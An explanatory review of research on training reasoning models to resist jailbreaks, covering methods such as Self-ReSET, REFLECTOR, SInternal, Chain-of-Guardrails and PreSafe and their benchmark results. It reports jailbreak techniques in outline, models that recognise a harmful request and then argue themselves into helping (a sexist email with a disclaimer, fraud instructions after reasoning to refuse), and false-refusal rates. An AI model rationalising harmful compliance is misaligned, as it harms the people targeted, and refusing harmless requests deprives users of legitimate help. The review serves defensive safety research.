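Backtracking's first version learned from unsafe openings in a fixed dataset, which may not resemble the mistakes a model makes itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, use reinforcement learning to teach reasoning models to recover from their own unsafe reasoning:

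1. The model reasons about a training prompt and answers it.
2. A guard model labels the reasoning token by token. Two unsafe labels in a row count as a failure.
3. The program cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe token and stores it with the prompt. It keeps the 256 most recent failures.
4. The model resumes from a stored failure and writes 16 different continuations.
5. A continuation earns 1 if it ends in a safe answer to a harmful request, or a safe answer that isn't a refusal to a harmless one. Otherwise it earns 0.

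The store changes as the model improves, so the model keeps training on recent mistakes. The training set had 3,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and a typical run took about 150 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. The released model runs without the guard.

The table compares the original models, ordinary reinforcement learning with the same reward, and Self-ReSET. Fortress is a set of jailbreak prompts written by experts.

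| Model | WildJailbreak, attack success | Fortress, attack success | XSTest, false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.9% → 29.5% → 8.7% | 50.4% → 33.6% → 17.6% | 8.8% → 4.8% → 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 51.2% → 12.2% → 5.4% | 52.0% → 25.8% → 12.3% | 3.6% → 8.8% → 1.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.0% → 17.2% → 4.9% | 51.1% → 37.3% → 22.8% | 1.2% → 1.5% → 3.6% |

The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is good evidence that practising recovery helps. The models that judged the final results were not used in training. Mathematics scores stayed about the same or rose slightly.

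The models still did badly against attacks whose harmful purpose was hidden inside reasoning that looked harmless. On one such test, the two DeepSeek models resisted 23.5% and 37% of attacks after training, up from none before.

### REFLECTOR: harm that appears late

*REFLECTOR* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) targets indirect jailbreaks, which hide a request in a puzzle or a task with several steps. The paper found that direct attacks produced harmful text at once, while indirect attacks produced it only after about 20 tokens. Training that mainly affects the opening words of a reply can therefore miss indirect attacks.

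To create training examples, the team took the model's own replies to 1,500 indirect attacks and cut each one off at a random step. GPT-5 then wrote a reflection that identified the mistake and suggested a safe direction, followed by a safe ending. Another 500 examples covered ordinary instructions. After fine-tuning, the model went through reinforcement learning with the reward

r = S + 0.3·R

S is 1 if the final answer is harmless and 0 if it is harmful. R is 1 if the model reflects and then gives a harmless answer, −1 if it reflects and still gives a harmful one, and 0 if it doesn't reflect. The model therefore gains nothing by adding a reflection if its final answer is still harmful.

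Across four indirect attacks, the attack success rate fell from 57–90% to 3–8% for Llama 3.1-8B and from 60–91% to 6–10% for Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning accounted for most of the improvement. On the attack used to create the training examples, it cut Llama's rate from 90.0% to 11.8%, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 7.7%. The defence also worked against other attacks. In a test on 100 conversations that approached a harmful request gradually, the attack success rate fell from 79% to 9%.

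Ma and colleagues also blocked the trained model from writing the marker that begins a reflection, and the success rate of the same training attack rose only from 7.7% to 9.2%. They conclude that the model has internalised the correction. The result is also consistent with the model becoming more likely to refuse in general, much like QwQ after its reasoning was cut off.

The final model's replies were only 2% longer on harmful requests and 4% longer on school mathematics problems, where response times rose by 9%. Its mathematics score rose from 84.5% to 90.2%. However, the experiments did not measure false refusals. REFLECTOR's perfect score on XSTest covers only the benchmark's 200 harmful prompts.

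### Early and late checks

Stopping a 512-token harmful answer after 32 tokens avoids generating 94% of it, while a check at the end saves none of that work. On a harmless answer, each early check only adds computation.

An early check can work as well as a late one when the harm is obvious. Phan and colleagues tested a single check at different positions on HEx-PHI, and attacks succeeded 11.1% of the time when the check came after one token and 11.8% when it came after 256. The forced openings in that test gave the model evidence of harm immediately, whereas an indirect attack may not do so in the first 20 tokens.

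Unfinished text can also be hard to judge. In Self-ReSET, Zhang and colleagues tested their guard model on 2,935 unfinished pieces of reasoning, using GPT-4o's judgments as the reference. The guard missed 904 unsafe pieces, about 35% of all the unsafe ones. Of the pieces it flagged, 94.2% were unsafe, which they take as confirmation that false alarms are rare. But nearly nine in ten of the pieces tested were unsafe. The figures imply that only about 340 were safe and that the guard wrongly flagged 104 of them, or about 30%. During training, a false alarm only gives the model unnecessary practice. A service that used the guard to stop answers could interrupt many harmless ones, although ordinary text should be easier to judge than reasoning about jailbreaks.

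Repeated checks give false alarms more chances to occur. If each check wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless answers and the errors were independent, 16 checks would flag 7.7% of them at least once. The real figure is probably lower, because successive checks cover much of the same text and tend to make the same errors.

Waiting has a drawback too, because harmful text in the context makes recovery harder. Self-ReSET made models continue from unsafe reasoning of different lengths and measured how often they still reached a safe answer.

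| Model after Self-ReSET training | 50 tokens | 500 tokens | Complete reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.8% | 45.0% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 82.1% | 65.0% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.7% | 83.0% | 81.1% |

The team describes recovery as stable across lengths, which fits Qwen3-8B but not the other two models. Without this training, all three models reached a safe answer less than 20% of the time at every length.

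Late corrections are also difficult when a service shows an answer as the model writes it. Sel and colleagues propose holding back the most recent tokens in a small buffer so that a program can delete them before the user sees them. If a correction removes more text than the buffer holds, the user has already seen some of it. A larger buffer allows later corrections but makes each word appear later.

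## SInternal: training a model to judge its own answers

Every self-check depends on the model recognising a harmful answer. In *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to answer safely could score below random guessing when they judged whether answers were safe. The team then trained models only to judge answers. This method, called SInternal, also made the models' own answers safer.

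### Safe answers, poor judgement

The test used three reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on text from its larger model R1. Each original model answered a set of jailbreak prompts. The original model and several safety-trained versions of it then classified each answer as safe or unsafe. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 provided the reference classifications.

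The results are F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision, P, is the share of flagged answers that are unsafe. Recall, R, is the share of unsafe answers that the model flags. The score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and it is low if either measure is low. The table gives F1 multiplied by 100.

| Judge | 7B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 62.4 | 63.8 | 60.4 |
| Original model | 48.4 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
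| After STAR-1 training | 32.2 | 59.3 | 53.9 |
| After reinforcement learning on answers | 54.7 | 64.7 | 73.4 |
| After SInternal training | 85.9 | 89.0 | 89.3 |

STAR-1 is a small public dataset for deliberative alignment. To build it, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 41,000 harmful requests with the relevant policy and had it reason about them. GPT-4o scored the results, and the team kept 1,000 examples with perfect scores. Fine-tuning an 8B model on them raised its average safety rate on four benchmarks from 55.7% to 94.6%.

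Yet STAR-1 training made all three models worse judges. The 7B model's F1 of 32.2 means it flagged only about a fifth of the unsafe answers, assuming at least half of its flags were correct. This fits Zhang, Zhang and Foerster's suspicion that safety training gives a model little practice at classifying text.

STAR-1 models may mainly have learned to recognise dangerous requests. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), the STAR-1-trained 7B model responded safely every time a harmful request appeared outright in a long text, but 45% of its responses were unsafe when it had to piece the request together from fragments.

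SInternal's high F1 scores call for more caution than STAR-1's low ones, because F1 gives no credit for recognising safe answers. If random guessing means tossing a fair coin, its expected F1 is π / (π + ½), where π is the share of answers that are unsafe. Random guessing's score of 62.4 for the 7B model then implies that about 83% of that model's answers were unsafe. A judge that flagged every answer would score about 91, above SInternal's 85.9. Flagging everything would also beat SInternal for the 8B model, but not for the 14B model. SInternal probably didn't teach the models to flag everything, since they still answered most harmless prompts, but the F1 scores can't rule it out.

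Claude also wrote the verdicts that SInternal models learned from, so part of their improvement may come from learning how Claude reads the policy.

When models judge requests instead of answers, they can be better at recognizing harm than at responding safely. In *SDGO*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 500 disguised harmful requests and asked them both to respond to each request and to say whether it was harmful. Qwen2.5-72B identified every request as harmful but resisted only 21% of them. However, all 500 requests were harmful, so a model that called everything harmful would also have scored 100% on identification.

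Ding and colleagues used this gap for training. During reinforcement learning, the model judges both the request and its own response. It earns 1 for a safe response to a request it considers harmful and −1 for a harmful response to such a request. The average attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 81% to 0%, although the test used the same four types of attack as the training. This works only if the model's judgements are good enough to learn from, and the F1 scores above suggest that some reasoning models would first need training as judges.

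### Training only on judgement

SInternal creates its training examples from the model's own answers:

1. The model writes eight answers to each training request. The requests are plainly harmful or harmless, with no jailbreaks among them.
2. Claude Sonnet 4 writes a critique of each answer and a verdict of safe or unsafe.
3. For each harmful request, the team keeps one safe answer and one unsafe answer. If all eight answers are safe, or all are unsafe, it discards the request. For each harmless request, it keeps one answer.
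4. The model learns to reproduce the critiques and verdicts, about 6,000 in all.

In symbols, the training minimises

−E[log P(c, v | q(x, y))]

where q(x, y) is a prompt that asks whether the answer y to the request x is safe, c is Claude's critique and v is its verdict. The average E runs over the training examples. The answer y appears only in the prompt, so the model gets no direct training in writing safe answers or refusals.

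Because step 3 pairs a safe and an unsafe answer to the same request, the model has to base its verdict on the answer. If every harmful request came with an unsafe answer, the model could predict the verdict from the request alone.

SInternal had a precedent in mathematics. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a team that overlaps with SInternal's, compared reinforcement learning on solving problems with reinforcement learning on judging solutions. Training Qwen2.5-3B to solve problems lowered its accuracy at judging another model's solutions from 59.8% to 55.2%. Training it only to judge its own solutions raised that accuracy to 65.7%. The model trained only to judge also solved 29.5% of problems across six benchmarks, slightly more than the 28.5% solved by the model trained to solve problems.

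The pattern was weaker in the 7-billion-parameter version. Training it to solve problems improved its judgement from 64.5% to 68.8%, almost as much as training it to judge. But the model trained to judge solved about as many problems as the model trained to solve them, while writing a quarter as much text.

In those experiments, a program compared each solution with the known answer, and the model generated its own reasons for accepting or rejecting it. SInternal models instead learn to imitate Claude's reasons, so training on thousands of explanations of harm could make their answers safer even if practice at judging does not.

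### Effects on the model's own answers

The table shows attack success on StrongREJECT's plain harmful requests and on two sets of jailbreaks, Fortress and WildJailbreak. The last two columns give the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model answered and the model's score on a mathematics benchmark.

| Model and training | StrongREJECT | Fortress | WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts answered | Mathematics |
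|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 50.2% | 39.0% | 56.0% | 90.8% | 89.2% |
| 7B, STAR-1 | 2.9% | 33.2% | 30.0% | 77.2% | 88.8% |
| 7B, SInternal | 7.0% | 22.6% | 21.6% | 89.6% | 88.4% |
| 8B, original | 44.7% | 51.2% | 48.4% | 96.0% | 85.2% |
| 8B, STAR-1 | 0.0% | 26.2% | 18.4% | 86.8% | 81.8% |
| 8B, SInternal | 1.6% | 18.6% | 13.6% | 92.0% | 84.4% |
| 14B, original | 41.2% | 52.6% | 44.4% | 95.6% | 88.2% |
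| 14B, STAR-1 | 0.6% | 28.2% | 18.4% | 94.0% | 89.6% |
| 14B, SInternal | 0.6% | 19.2% | 6.8% | 98.0% | 89.6% |

Training the model to judge answers also made its own answers safer. The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on the 14B model fell from 44.4% to 6.8%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. Llama Guard 3 judged these answers and had no part in the training, so the result doesn't depend on Claude's verdicts.

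SInternal's advantage over STAR-1 is less certain. Wang, Tu and colleagues tested STAR-1, their own method, on WildJailbreak, also with 250 prompts and a Llama Guard judge, and reported attack success rates of 12.4%, 7.2% and 7.2% for the same three models. Those rates are lower than SInternal's for the 7B and 8B models and almost the same for the 14B model. The SInternal team added harmless examples to STAR-1's training data to limit false refusals. Wang, Tu and colleagues found that this addition lowered the average safety rate from 94.0% to 90.3%, which explains some of the discrepancy between the two teams' STAR-1 results, but probably not all of it.

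Reinforcement learning on the model's answers also did better than SInternal alone. The reward came from Qwen3Guard, a guard model that classified whether each answer was safe and whether it was a refusal. Starting from the original 7B model, this training reduced attack success on WildJailbreak to 12.4%, compared with 21.6% for SInternal. Combining the two worked best. Reinforcement learning that started from the SInternal model reduced the rate to 3.2%, and to 0.4% for the 14B model. Training a model to judge its answers therefore seems more useful as preparation for reinforcement learning than as a replacement for it.

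Wang, Xu and colleagues at Huawei (2026) later repeated the combined training in *Beyond Routine Compliance*. They reported that attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 83.0% to 39.7% for the 7B model, compared with 3.2% after training in the original paper. Their judge was stricter and counted controversial answers as well as unsafe ones. Under the same judge, the rate for two newer models fell from 82% to 2.3% (Qwen3-4B) and from 77% to 1.5% (Qwen3-8B). These final rates may be somewhat too low, because the judge was a version of Qwen3Guard, which had supplied the reward in the original experiments.

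### The critique matters more than the verdict

Zhang, Chen and colleagues retrained the 14B model with parts of the examples missing.

| Training examples | StrongREJECT | Fortress | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique and verdict | 0.6% | 19.2% | 6.8% |
| Verdict only | 2.9% | 46.8% | 22.4% |
| Critique only | 7.3% | 18.8% | 7.6% |

Without the critiques, most of the protection against jailbreaks disappeared, and attacks on Fortress succeeded almost as often as against the original model. Removing the verdicts instead left jailbreak resistance about the same, but the model did worse on plain harmful requests.

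These results qualify the claim that learning to judge makes answers safer. A model that learns only to say "safe" or "unsafe" improves much less in safety than one that learns to explain why. The explanations may teach the model to think through the consequences of an answer, but they also give it far more text to learn from than one-word verdicts. It would be useful to compare the model trained on explained verdicts with one trained on the same amount of text explaining harms, but not asked to judge anything.

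Training a model to judge its own answers worked moderately better than training it to judge another model's. Swapping the training examples of the 7B and 8B models, so that each learned to judge the other's answers, raised attack success on WildJailbreak from 21.6% to 27.6% for the 7B model and from 13.6% to 19.6% for the 8B model. Both rates were still far below those of the original models, and about five-sixths of the improvement remained. A developer could therefore reuse one set of critiques for several models and keep most of the benefit.

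Replacing the policy's short list of rules with the 14 detailed categories of Llama Guard 4 made little difference. The 14B model's attack success rate stayed at 6.8% on WildJailbreak and rose from 19.2% to 21.0% on Fortress.

### Costs in refusals and other abilities

SInternal caused fewer false refusals than STAR-1 in all three models. Compared with the original models, the share of harmless XSTest prompts answered fell by 1.2 points for the 7B model and 4 points for the 8B model, and rose by 2.4 points for the 14B model. Having fewer false refusals than STAR-1 may be another benefit of the paired examples, which show the model both safe and unsafe responses to alarming requests. Mathematics scores changed by less than 2 points.

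The Huawei team found that models handled trick questions worse after SInternal and reinforcement learning, a decline that mathematics tests would not reveal. The 1,000 questions, such as whether staying up late makes life longer because it adds waking hours, had hidden false premises. The 7B model's average score fell from 2.12 to 1.31 out of 5, Qwen3-4B's from 3.63 to 3.18, and Qwen3-8B's from 3.95 to 3.77. Wang, Xu and colleagues ran each training configuration once and didn't score the models between the two stages, so either stage could have caused the drops.

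Teaching models to handle 72,000 trick questions before SInternal training reduced the average attack success rate across three models and three benchmarks from 17.4% to 15.1%. The 7B model improved most on WildJailbreak, where the rate fell from 39.7% to 27.9%, but two of the nine results got worse.

### Attacks aimed at the reasoning

SInternal gave little protection against H-CoT, a benchmark of attacks that steer a model's chain of thought towards helping with harmful requests. The table shows attack success before and after reinforcement learning.

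| Starting point | 7B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% → 96% | 100% → 94% | 100% → 96% |
| STAR-1 | 98% → 98% | 100% → 78% | 100% → 98% |
| SInternal | 92% → 64% | 94% → 38% | 90% → 62% |

Training on judgement alone left attack success at 90% or more, but it prepared the models to learn more from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had little effect from the other starting points, except on the 8B model with STAR-1. Even with both kinds of training, attacks succeeded more than half the time against two of the three models.

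Many H-CoT attacks also succeed against models trained with Self-ReSET. Zhang and colleagues' 7B and 8B models resisted 23.5% and 37% of them, compared with 36% and 62% for SInternal with reinforcement learning. The comparison is rough because the tests sampled responses differently.

One likely reason is that SInternal teaches a model to judge finished answers, while H-CoT corrupts the reasoning before an answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues say extending their method to checks during reasoning is an open problem.

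Results were mixed on the Trotter benchmark, which also targets reasoning but uses multi-step tasks. SInternal and reinforcement learning together lowered the attack success rate from 54.0% to 21.7% for the 14B model but left it unchanged at 23.7% for the 7B model.

### How often the models check themselves

The SInternal models received no instruction to check their answers during these attacks. To find out whether they checked them anyway, the team used GPT-4o to review the 14B model's reasoning and final answers for WildJailbreak prompts.

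| Training | Responses with a check | Safe when there was a check | Safe overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.0% | 100.0% | 30.4% |
| STAR-1 | 28.4% | 95.8% | 59.6% |
| SInternal | 50.4% | 99.2% | 78.8% |

After SInternal training, the model checked itself about half the time, and 99.2% of the responses that included a check were safe. Zhang, Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has absorbed the safety policy. Smaller models checked themselves less often, though the rate rose from 5.0% to 28.0% for the 7B model and from 26.8% to 36.8% for the 8B model.

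The 99.2% figure doesn't show that the checks made the responses safe. GPT-4o counted a check whenever the reasoning recognised a risk or considered harmful consequences. A model that is about to refuse will usually mention a risk, so many of these checks may be part of a refusal already under way. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) could often use other reasoning models' internal state at the first reasoning token to predict whether they would refuse. The original 14B model also responded safely every time it made a check, so training can't have made its checks more reliable by this measure.

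More frequent checks also don't explain all of the improvement. If the last two columns use the same standard of safety, the safe share of the 14B model's responses without a visible check rose from about 17% to 58%. The columns may use different standards, however, because the figures for the original 8B model are inconsistent. Safe responses with a check make up 26.4% of all its responses, but its overall safety rate is only 20.8%.

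A better test would prevent the model from checking and measure how many more attacks succeed. When Ma and colleagues did this with REFLECTOR, attack success barely changed.

An example from the SInternal paper suggests that the trained model may be judging the request rather than an answer. A user asks for a persuasive speech that glorifies eating disorders and says it is for a screenplay about a dystopia. Without drafting the speech, the 14B model reasons that it could harm vulnerable people even as fiction, then declines and offers other ideas for the screenplay. In training, the model judged complete answers, but here it predicts the harm from the request, much as o1 does after deliberative alignment.

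## Models that recognise a danger and then argue themselves into helping

A model can correctly judge that a request is harmful and still help, because it keeps reasoning afterwards and may overrule that judgement. Two papers from October 2025 call this self-jailbreaking. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues) studied it with jailbreak prompts, and *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach) studied it with plain harmful requests.

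A mild example comes from *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* by In, Kim and colleagues (2026). They told a small reasoning model to first consider whether a request was harmful, and not to respond if it was. A user then asked for a sexist email about a colleague. The model reasoned that such an email would be unethical and might count as harassment. It wrote one anyway because the user had asked for it, adding that it didn't condone such behaviour.

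### Noticing, analysing and choosing a reply

Mao and colleagues divide a model's reasoning into three stages: risk awareness, risk analysis and response strategy. The model first identifies whether the request is dangerous, then assesses how serious the danger is and what the user might want, and finally decides how to reply.

One study tested open reasoning models on 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak. Llama Guard judged the answers, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged whether the reasoning had identified the risk. In nearly 80% of the harmful answers analysed, the model had noticed the danger before answering. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 93.7%.

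They then sorted these cases by how the model overrode its own judgement:

| Model | Added a warning | Assumed a harmless purpose | Faulty logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.0% | 40.9% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 58.5% | 39.2% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9% | 36.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.2% | 38.6% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.0% | 36.9% | 4.2% |

In the most common type, the model gives the harmful answer with a disclaimer, as if that made it safe. The sexist email is an example. In the second type, the model assumes the user has a good reason for asking, such as being a student. In the third, contradictory instructions in the prompt lead the model to a wrong conclusion. Two human experts largely agreed with the automatic labels (correlations of 0.83 and 0.85).

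The 93.7% figure covers only harmful answers. If a model recognises the danger in almost every harmful request, almost all its failures will come after it has done so, even if it usually refuses. The figure suggests that DeepSeek-R1 seldom misses a danger, but it doesn't show how often the model recognises one and helps anyway. Some of the warnings may also involve little argument, since a model that would answer anyway could add a routine disclaimer.

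### Do the excuses cause the harmful answers?

Yong and Bach studied models that had learned to refuse harmful requests and then received further training in mathematics, science or coding. On StrongREJECT's plain requests, the original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, while the reasoning versions did so 60% to 95% of the time. Between 20% and 60% of those harmful answers followed reasoning that included at least one sentence excusing the decision to help. This share is lower than Mao and colleagues' 80%, probably in part because they counted every harmful answer that followed a recognised risk.

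The reasoning models could still recognise harm. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the reasoning correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked the models to classify the requests, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. That test included no harmless requests, but the reasoning models that In and colleagues tested also scored nearly perfectly on a measure that requires telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

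To see how the excuses affected the model, Yong and Bach examined 102 cases by hand. They paused the model at each excuse and had it rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone. They then compared how the two versions shifted the model's internal activations along two directions, one associated with complying and one with perceiving harm. The excuses raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9, while the replacement sentences changed both scores by 0.2 or less.

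These scores describe the model's internal state, so a second experiment, which measured its answers, provides more direct evidence. Yong and Bach let the model write its excuse, then pushed its activations back towards perceiving harm. The model helped about 90% of the time without this intervention, and refused more often as the push grew stronger.

Excuses don't always lead to harmful answers, however. When Yong and Bach added just 50 safety examples to one model's reasoning training, it refused more than 95% of harmful requests. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse. The extra training seems to have reduced compliance without eliminating the excuses.

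Other work also finds that noticing a danger and refusing are separate steps. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) examined a medical model that refused 14 unsafe requests and fulfilled 6. The model registered similar safety concerns in both groups, but never formed a decision to refuse the 6 it fulfilled. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models as software agents on ordinary tasks with hidden risks. Agents that recognised a risk tended to act more safely, but some still took the unsafe action.

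### Chain-of-Guardrails

Mao and colleagues' remedy, Chain-of-Guardrails, retrains a model on corrected versions of its own reasoning. The model first responds to about 15,000 harmful requests, and a classifier identifies any override and its type. The model then repairs its reasoning, following instructions written for that type. There are two versions:

- Safety Recomposition keeps the part where the model notices the risk and rewrites the analysis and the choice of reply.
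- Safety Backtrack keeps all the original reasoning and adds a self-check that revisits the mistake before the final answer.

Safety Backtrack could teach the model to write the very excuses it is supposed to correct. To prevent this, training minimises

−Σₜ∈C log P(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

where x is the request, yₜ is the token at position t, and C includes only positions in the self-check and the final answer. The model therefore sees the flawed reasoning as context but doesn't learn to reproduce it. When Mao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the whole text instead, attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 8.0% to 22.4%.

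The table gives results for Qwen3-32B. SafeKey is a rival method that strengthens a model's internal safety signals as it begins to reason. SORRY-Bench contains plain harmful requests, and the reasoning score is the average of scores on science, mathematics and coding tests.

| Training | SORRY-Bench, attack success | WildJailbreak, attack success | Rewriting by a second model, attack success | Reasoning score |
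|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 35.2% | 80.4% | 85.8% |
| STAR-1 | 18.4% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 77.0% |
| SafeKey | 20.0% | 7.3% | 10.4% | 75.0% |
| Safety Backtrack | 14.8% | 8.8% | 23.2% | 83.6% |
| Safety Recomposition | 7.3% | 3.2% | 17.1% | 84.9% |

The clearest advantage is that reasoning ability fell by only one or two points, compared with 9 to 11 for STAR-1 and SafeKey. SafeKey still did better against requests that a second model had rewritten.

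Mao and colleagues also retested Reasoning-to-Defend, which has a model label each step of its reasoning as safe or unsafe. On Qwen3-8B, it lowered the reasoning score from 81.3% to 61.4%, a much larger drop than its inventors had reported for other models. The two versions of Chain-of-Guardrails kept the score at about 80%.

Both the safety tests and the set used to create the training examples contained only harmful requests, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from better judgement and how much from a greater tendency to refuse.

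### Three faults in reasoning about safety

Excuses can also enter a model through its safety training. In May 2025, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned smaller models on DeepSeek-R1's safe responses to jailbreaks and found that it helped surprisingly little. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate of requests rewritten by a second model fell only from 66% to 54%. The team traced the problem to three faults in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning:

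- It never considers whether the request is harmful.
- It recognises the harm but overthinks the request. It may debate whether to help, consider how far to go along with the user's framing, or mention harmful details along the way.
- Its answer contradicts its reasoning, for example by helping after the reasoning has concluded that it should refuse.

A mild form of overthinking caused much of the harm. In these examples, the model rejects the dangerous part of a request but considers playing the character or continuing the story that the user set up. The response is safe, so it passes a guard model's check. Filtering with a guard model raised the share of these examples from 33% to 66% because it removed so many others.

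Removing every other kind of faulty example did not help, but also removing the examples of mild overthinking cut the attack success rate from 45% to 21%. Apparently, a model that learns to go along with a harmless disguise becomes more likely to comply with the harmful request inside it.

Only 6.6% of DeepSeek-R1's original responses had none of these faults, so the team changed the instructions used to generate the training examples. Each new training set had 1,000 safe responses to jailbreaks and 100 answers to harmless requests. The table shows average results for four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Attack success is measured on requests rewritten by a second model, and the last column is the average score on two mathematics tests and one coding test.

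| Reasoning in the training examples | Attack success | False refusals on XSTest | Mathematics and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 76% | 2.0% | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1's usual reasoning | 63% | 1.9% | 64.0% |
| Looks for risks | 26% | 5.5% | 65.1% |
| Looks for risks, refuses at once and stays consistent | 13% | 7.5% | 62.7% |
| Short reasoning by GPT-4o | 14% | 6.9% | 63.7% |
| Checklist of eight kinds of harm | 7% | 9.4% | 64.1% |
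| None, only a fixed refusal | 39% | 4.8% | 56.0% |

Telling DeepSeek-R1 to look for risks addressed the first fault and lowered the attack success rate from 63% to 26%. Adding instructions against overthinking and contradiction halved that rate. The team added these two instructions together and didn't report how often each fault occurred after training, so the separate effect of each instruction is unknown.

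After the improved training, the model's answers still sometimes contradicted its reasoning. In one case, the model reasoned that it should refuse and began its answer with an apology, but then gave instructions for fraud. *Chain of Risk*, which tested 15 models, also found harmful answers after reasoning that looked safe.

Short reasoning and checklists worked about as well as the improved long reasoning. Zhang, Loye and colleagues compared the examples and found that the longer ones added speculation, such as whether the user was merely curious, that rarely changed the verdict. A shorter check therefore omits little that affects the verdict and gives the model fewer chances to justify helping.

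The attack tests used only 50 harmful questions, so one more failure raises a model's failure rate by two percentage points. The reported false refusal rates may be lower than they would be in real use, because the 100 harmless training requests came from XSTest, the same benchmark that supplied the test prompts.

### Training the decision to come first

If excuses arise during reasoning, a model could decide whether to refuse before it starts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, designed a training method called PreSafe to do this. They had noticed that their reasoning models refused harmful requests much more reliably with the chain of thought switched off, so they used models in that state as a source of safety decisions. Training works as follows:

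1. A safe model, such as the same reasoning model with its chain of thought switched off, responds to a set of requests. The team records whether it refuses each one.
2. BERT, a small language model, learns to predict these decisions from the requests. For each new request, it gives a probability q that the safe model would refuse.
3. The reasoning model reads the request. Averaging its internal representations over the whole request gives a vector z, which an added linear layer turns into a refusal probability, p = σ(w · z + b).
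4. Training brings p closer to q. It also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests without reasoning and to reason as usual about harmless ones.

The combined loss is

L = L_task − λ · E[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

where L_task is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the responses and λ sets the weight of the safety signal. For example, if BERT gives a request a 90% chance of refusal and the linear layer gives it 30%, the safety term (before multiplying by λ) is about 1.12. If the linear layer also gives 90%, the term falls to about 0.33.

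Training adjusts the reasoning model along with the linear layer, so the model learns to represent requests in a way that makes the decision easy to extract. PreSafe then discards BERT and the linear layer, so it adds no computation when the model is in use, but nothing forces the released model to act on the decision. The model refuses only because it learned to do so through L_task.

Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 to generate about 5,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless training requests, and tested six models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the models.

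| Test | Before training | Reasoning-to-Defend | PreSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by a second model | 44–69% | 0–40% | 0–4% |
| Optimised strings | 26–53% | 0–17% | 0–6% |
| Hand-written templates | 62–89% | 3–33% | 0–3% |
| StrongREJECT, plain requests | 26–67% | 2–16% | 3–7% |
| WildJailbreak | 51–64% | 33–65% | 14–25% |

An attack counted as successful whenever the model did not refuse, so the scoring favours a method that teaches flat refusals over one that teaches safe partial answers.

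The safety signal matters most when the request is disguised. Without it, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only to refuse harmful requests outright failed on 53.6% of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 18.8% for full PreSafe. On plain requests, the figures were 11.2% and 5.4%. Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained the same base model on fixed refusals, and rewritten requests succeeded 64% of the time. Copying immediate refusals apparently doesn't teach this model to recognise danger in disguised requests.

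PreSafe had little effect on mathematics and science scores in the two models the team tested. After training, the models wrongly refused 7.0% to 13.8% of 500 ordinary instructions, compared with 4.0% to 16.8% before. The rate fell for some models but rose from 4.0% to 11.4% for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. These rates are high for everyday requests, and the team didn't test harmless requests that sound dangerous or resemble jailbreaks.

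Reasoning-to-Defend did much worse, refusing 37% to 72% of the same instructions. It had produced few false refusals in its inventors' own tests, so the result may depend on the models or on how Chen and colleagues reproduced the method.

### Which order works better on disguised requests?

A model that decides whether to refuse before it reasons has no chain of thought in which to justify helping. But it must decide from the request alone, and a jailbreak may hide the danger in that request. PreSafe's results are consistent with this concern, since attacks succeeded several times as often on WildJailbreak as on plain requests.

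In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a simpler method. In three DeepSeek models, internal activity associated with refusing stayed fairly strong while the model read a harmful request, then dropped at the first token of its reasoning. Forcing the 8-billion-parameter model to begin with a single safety-related word cut the attack success rate on plain requests from 37% to 4%.

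They then trained an artificial token, SafeToken, to replace that word. It reduced attack success on plain requests to 2.2%, but on WildJailbreak only from 50.8% to 23.2%. STAR-1, which trains the model to reason about the request, reached 7.8% on WildJailbreak but made more errors on XSTest (25.2%, against 11.6% for SafeToken). Yang and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks change how the model judges the request before it starts to write, and preserving that judgement doesn't help if it is already wrong.

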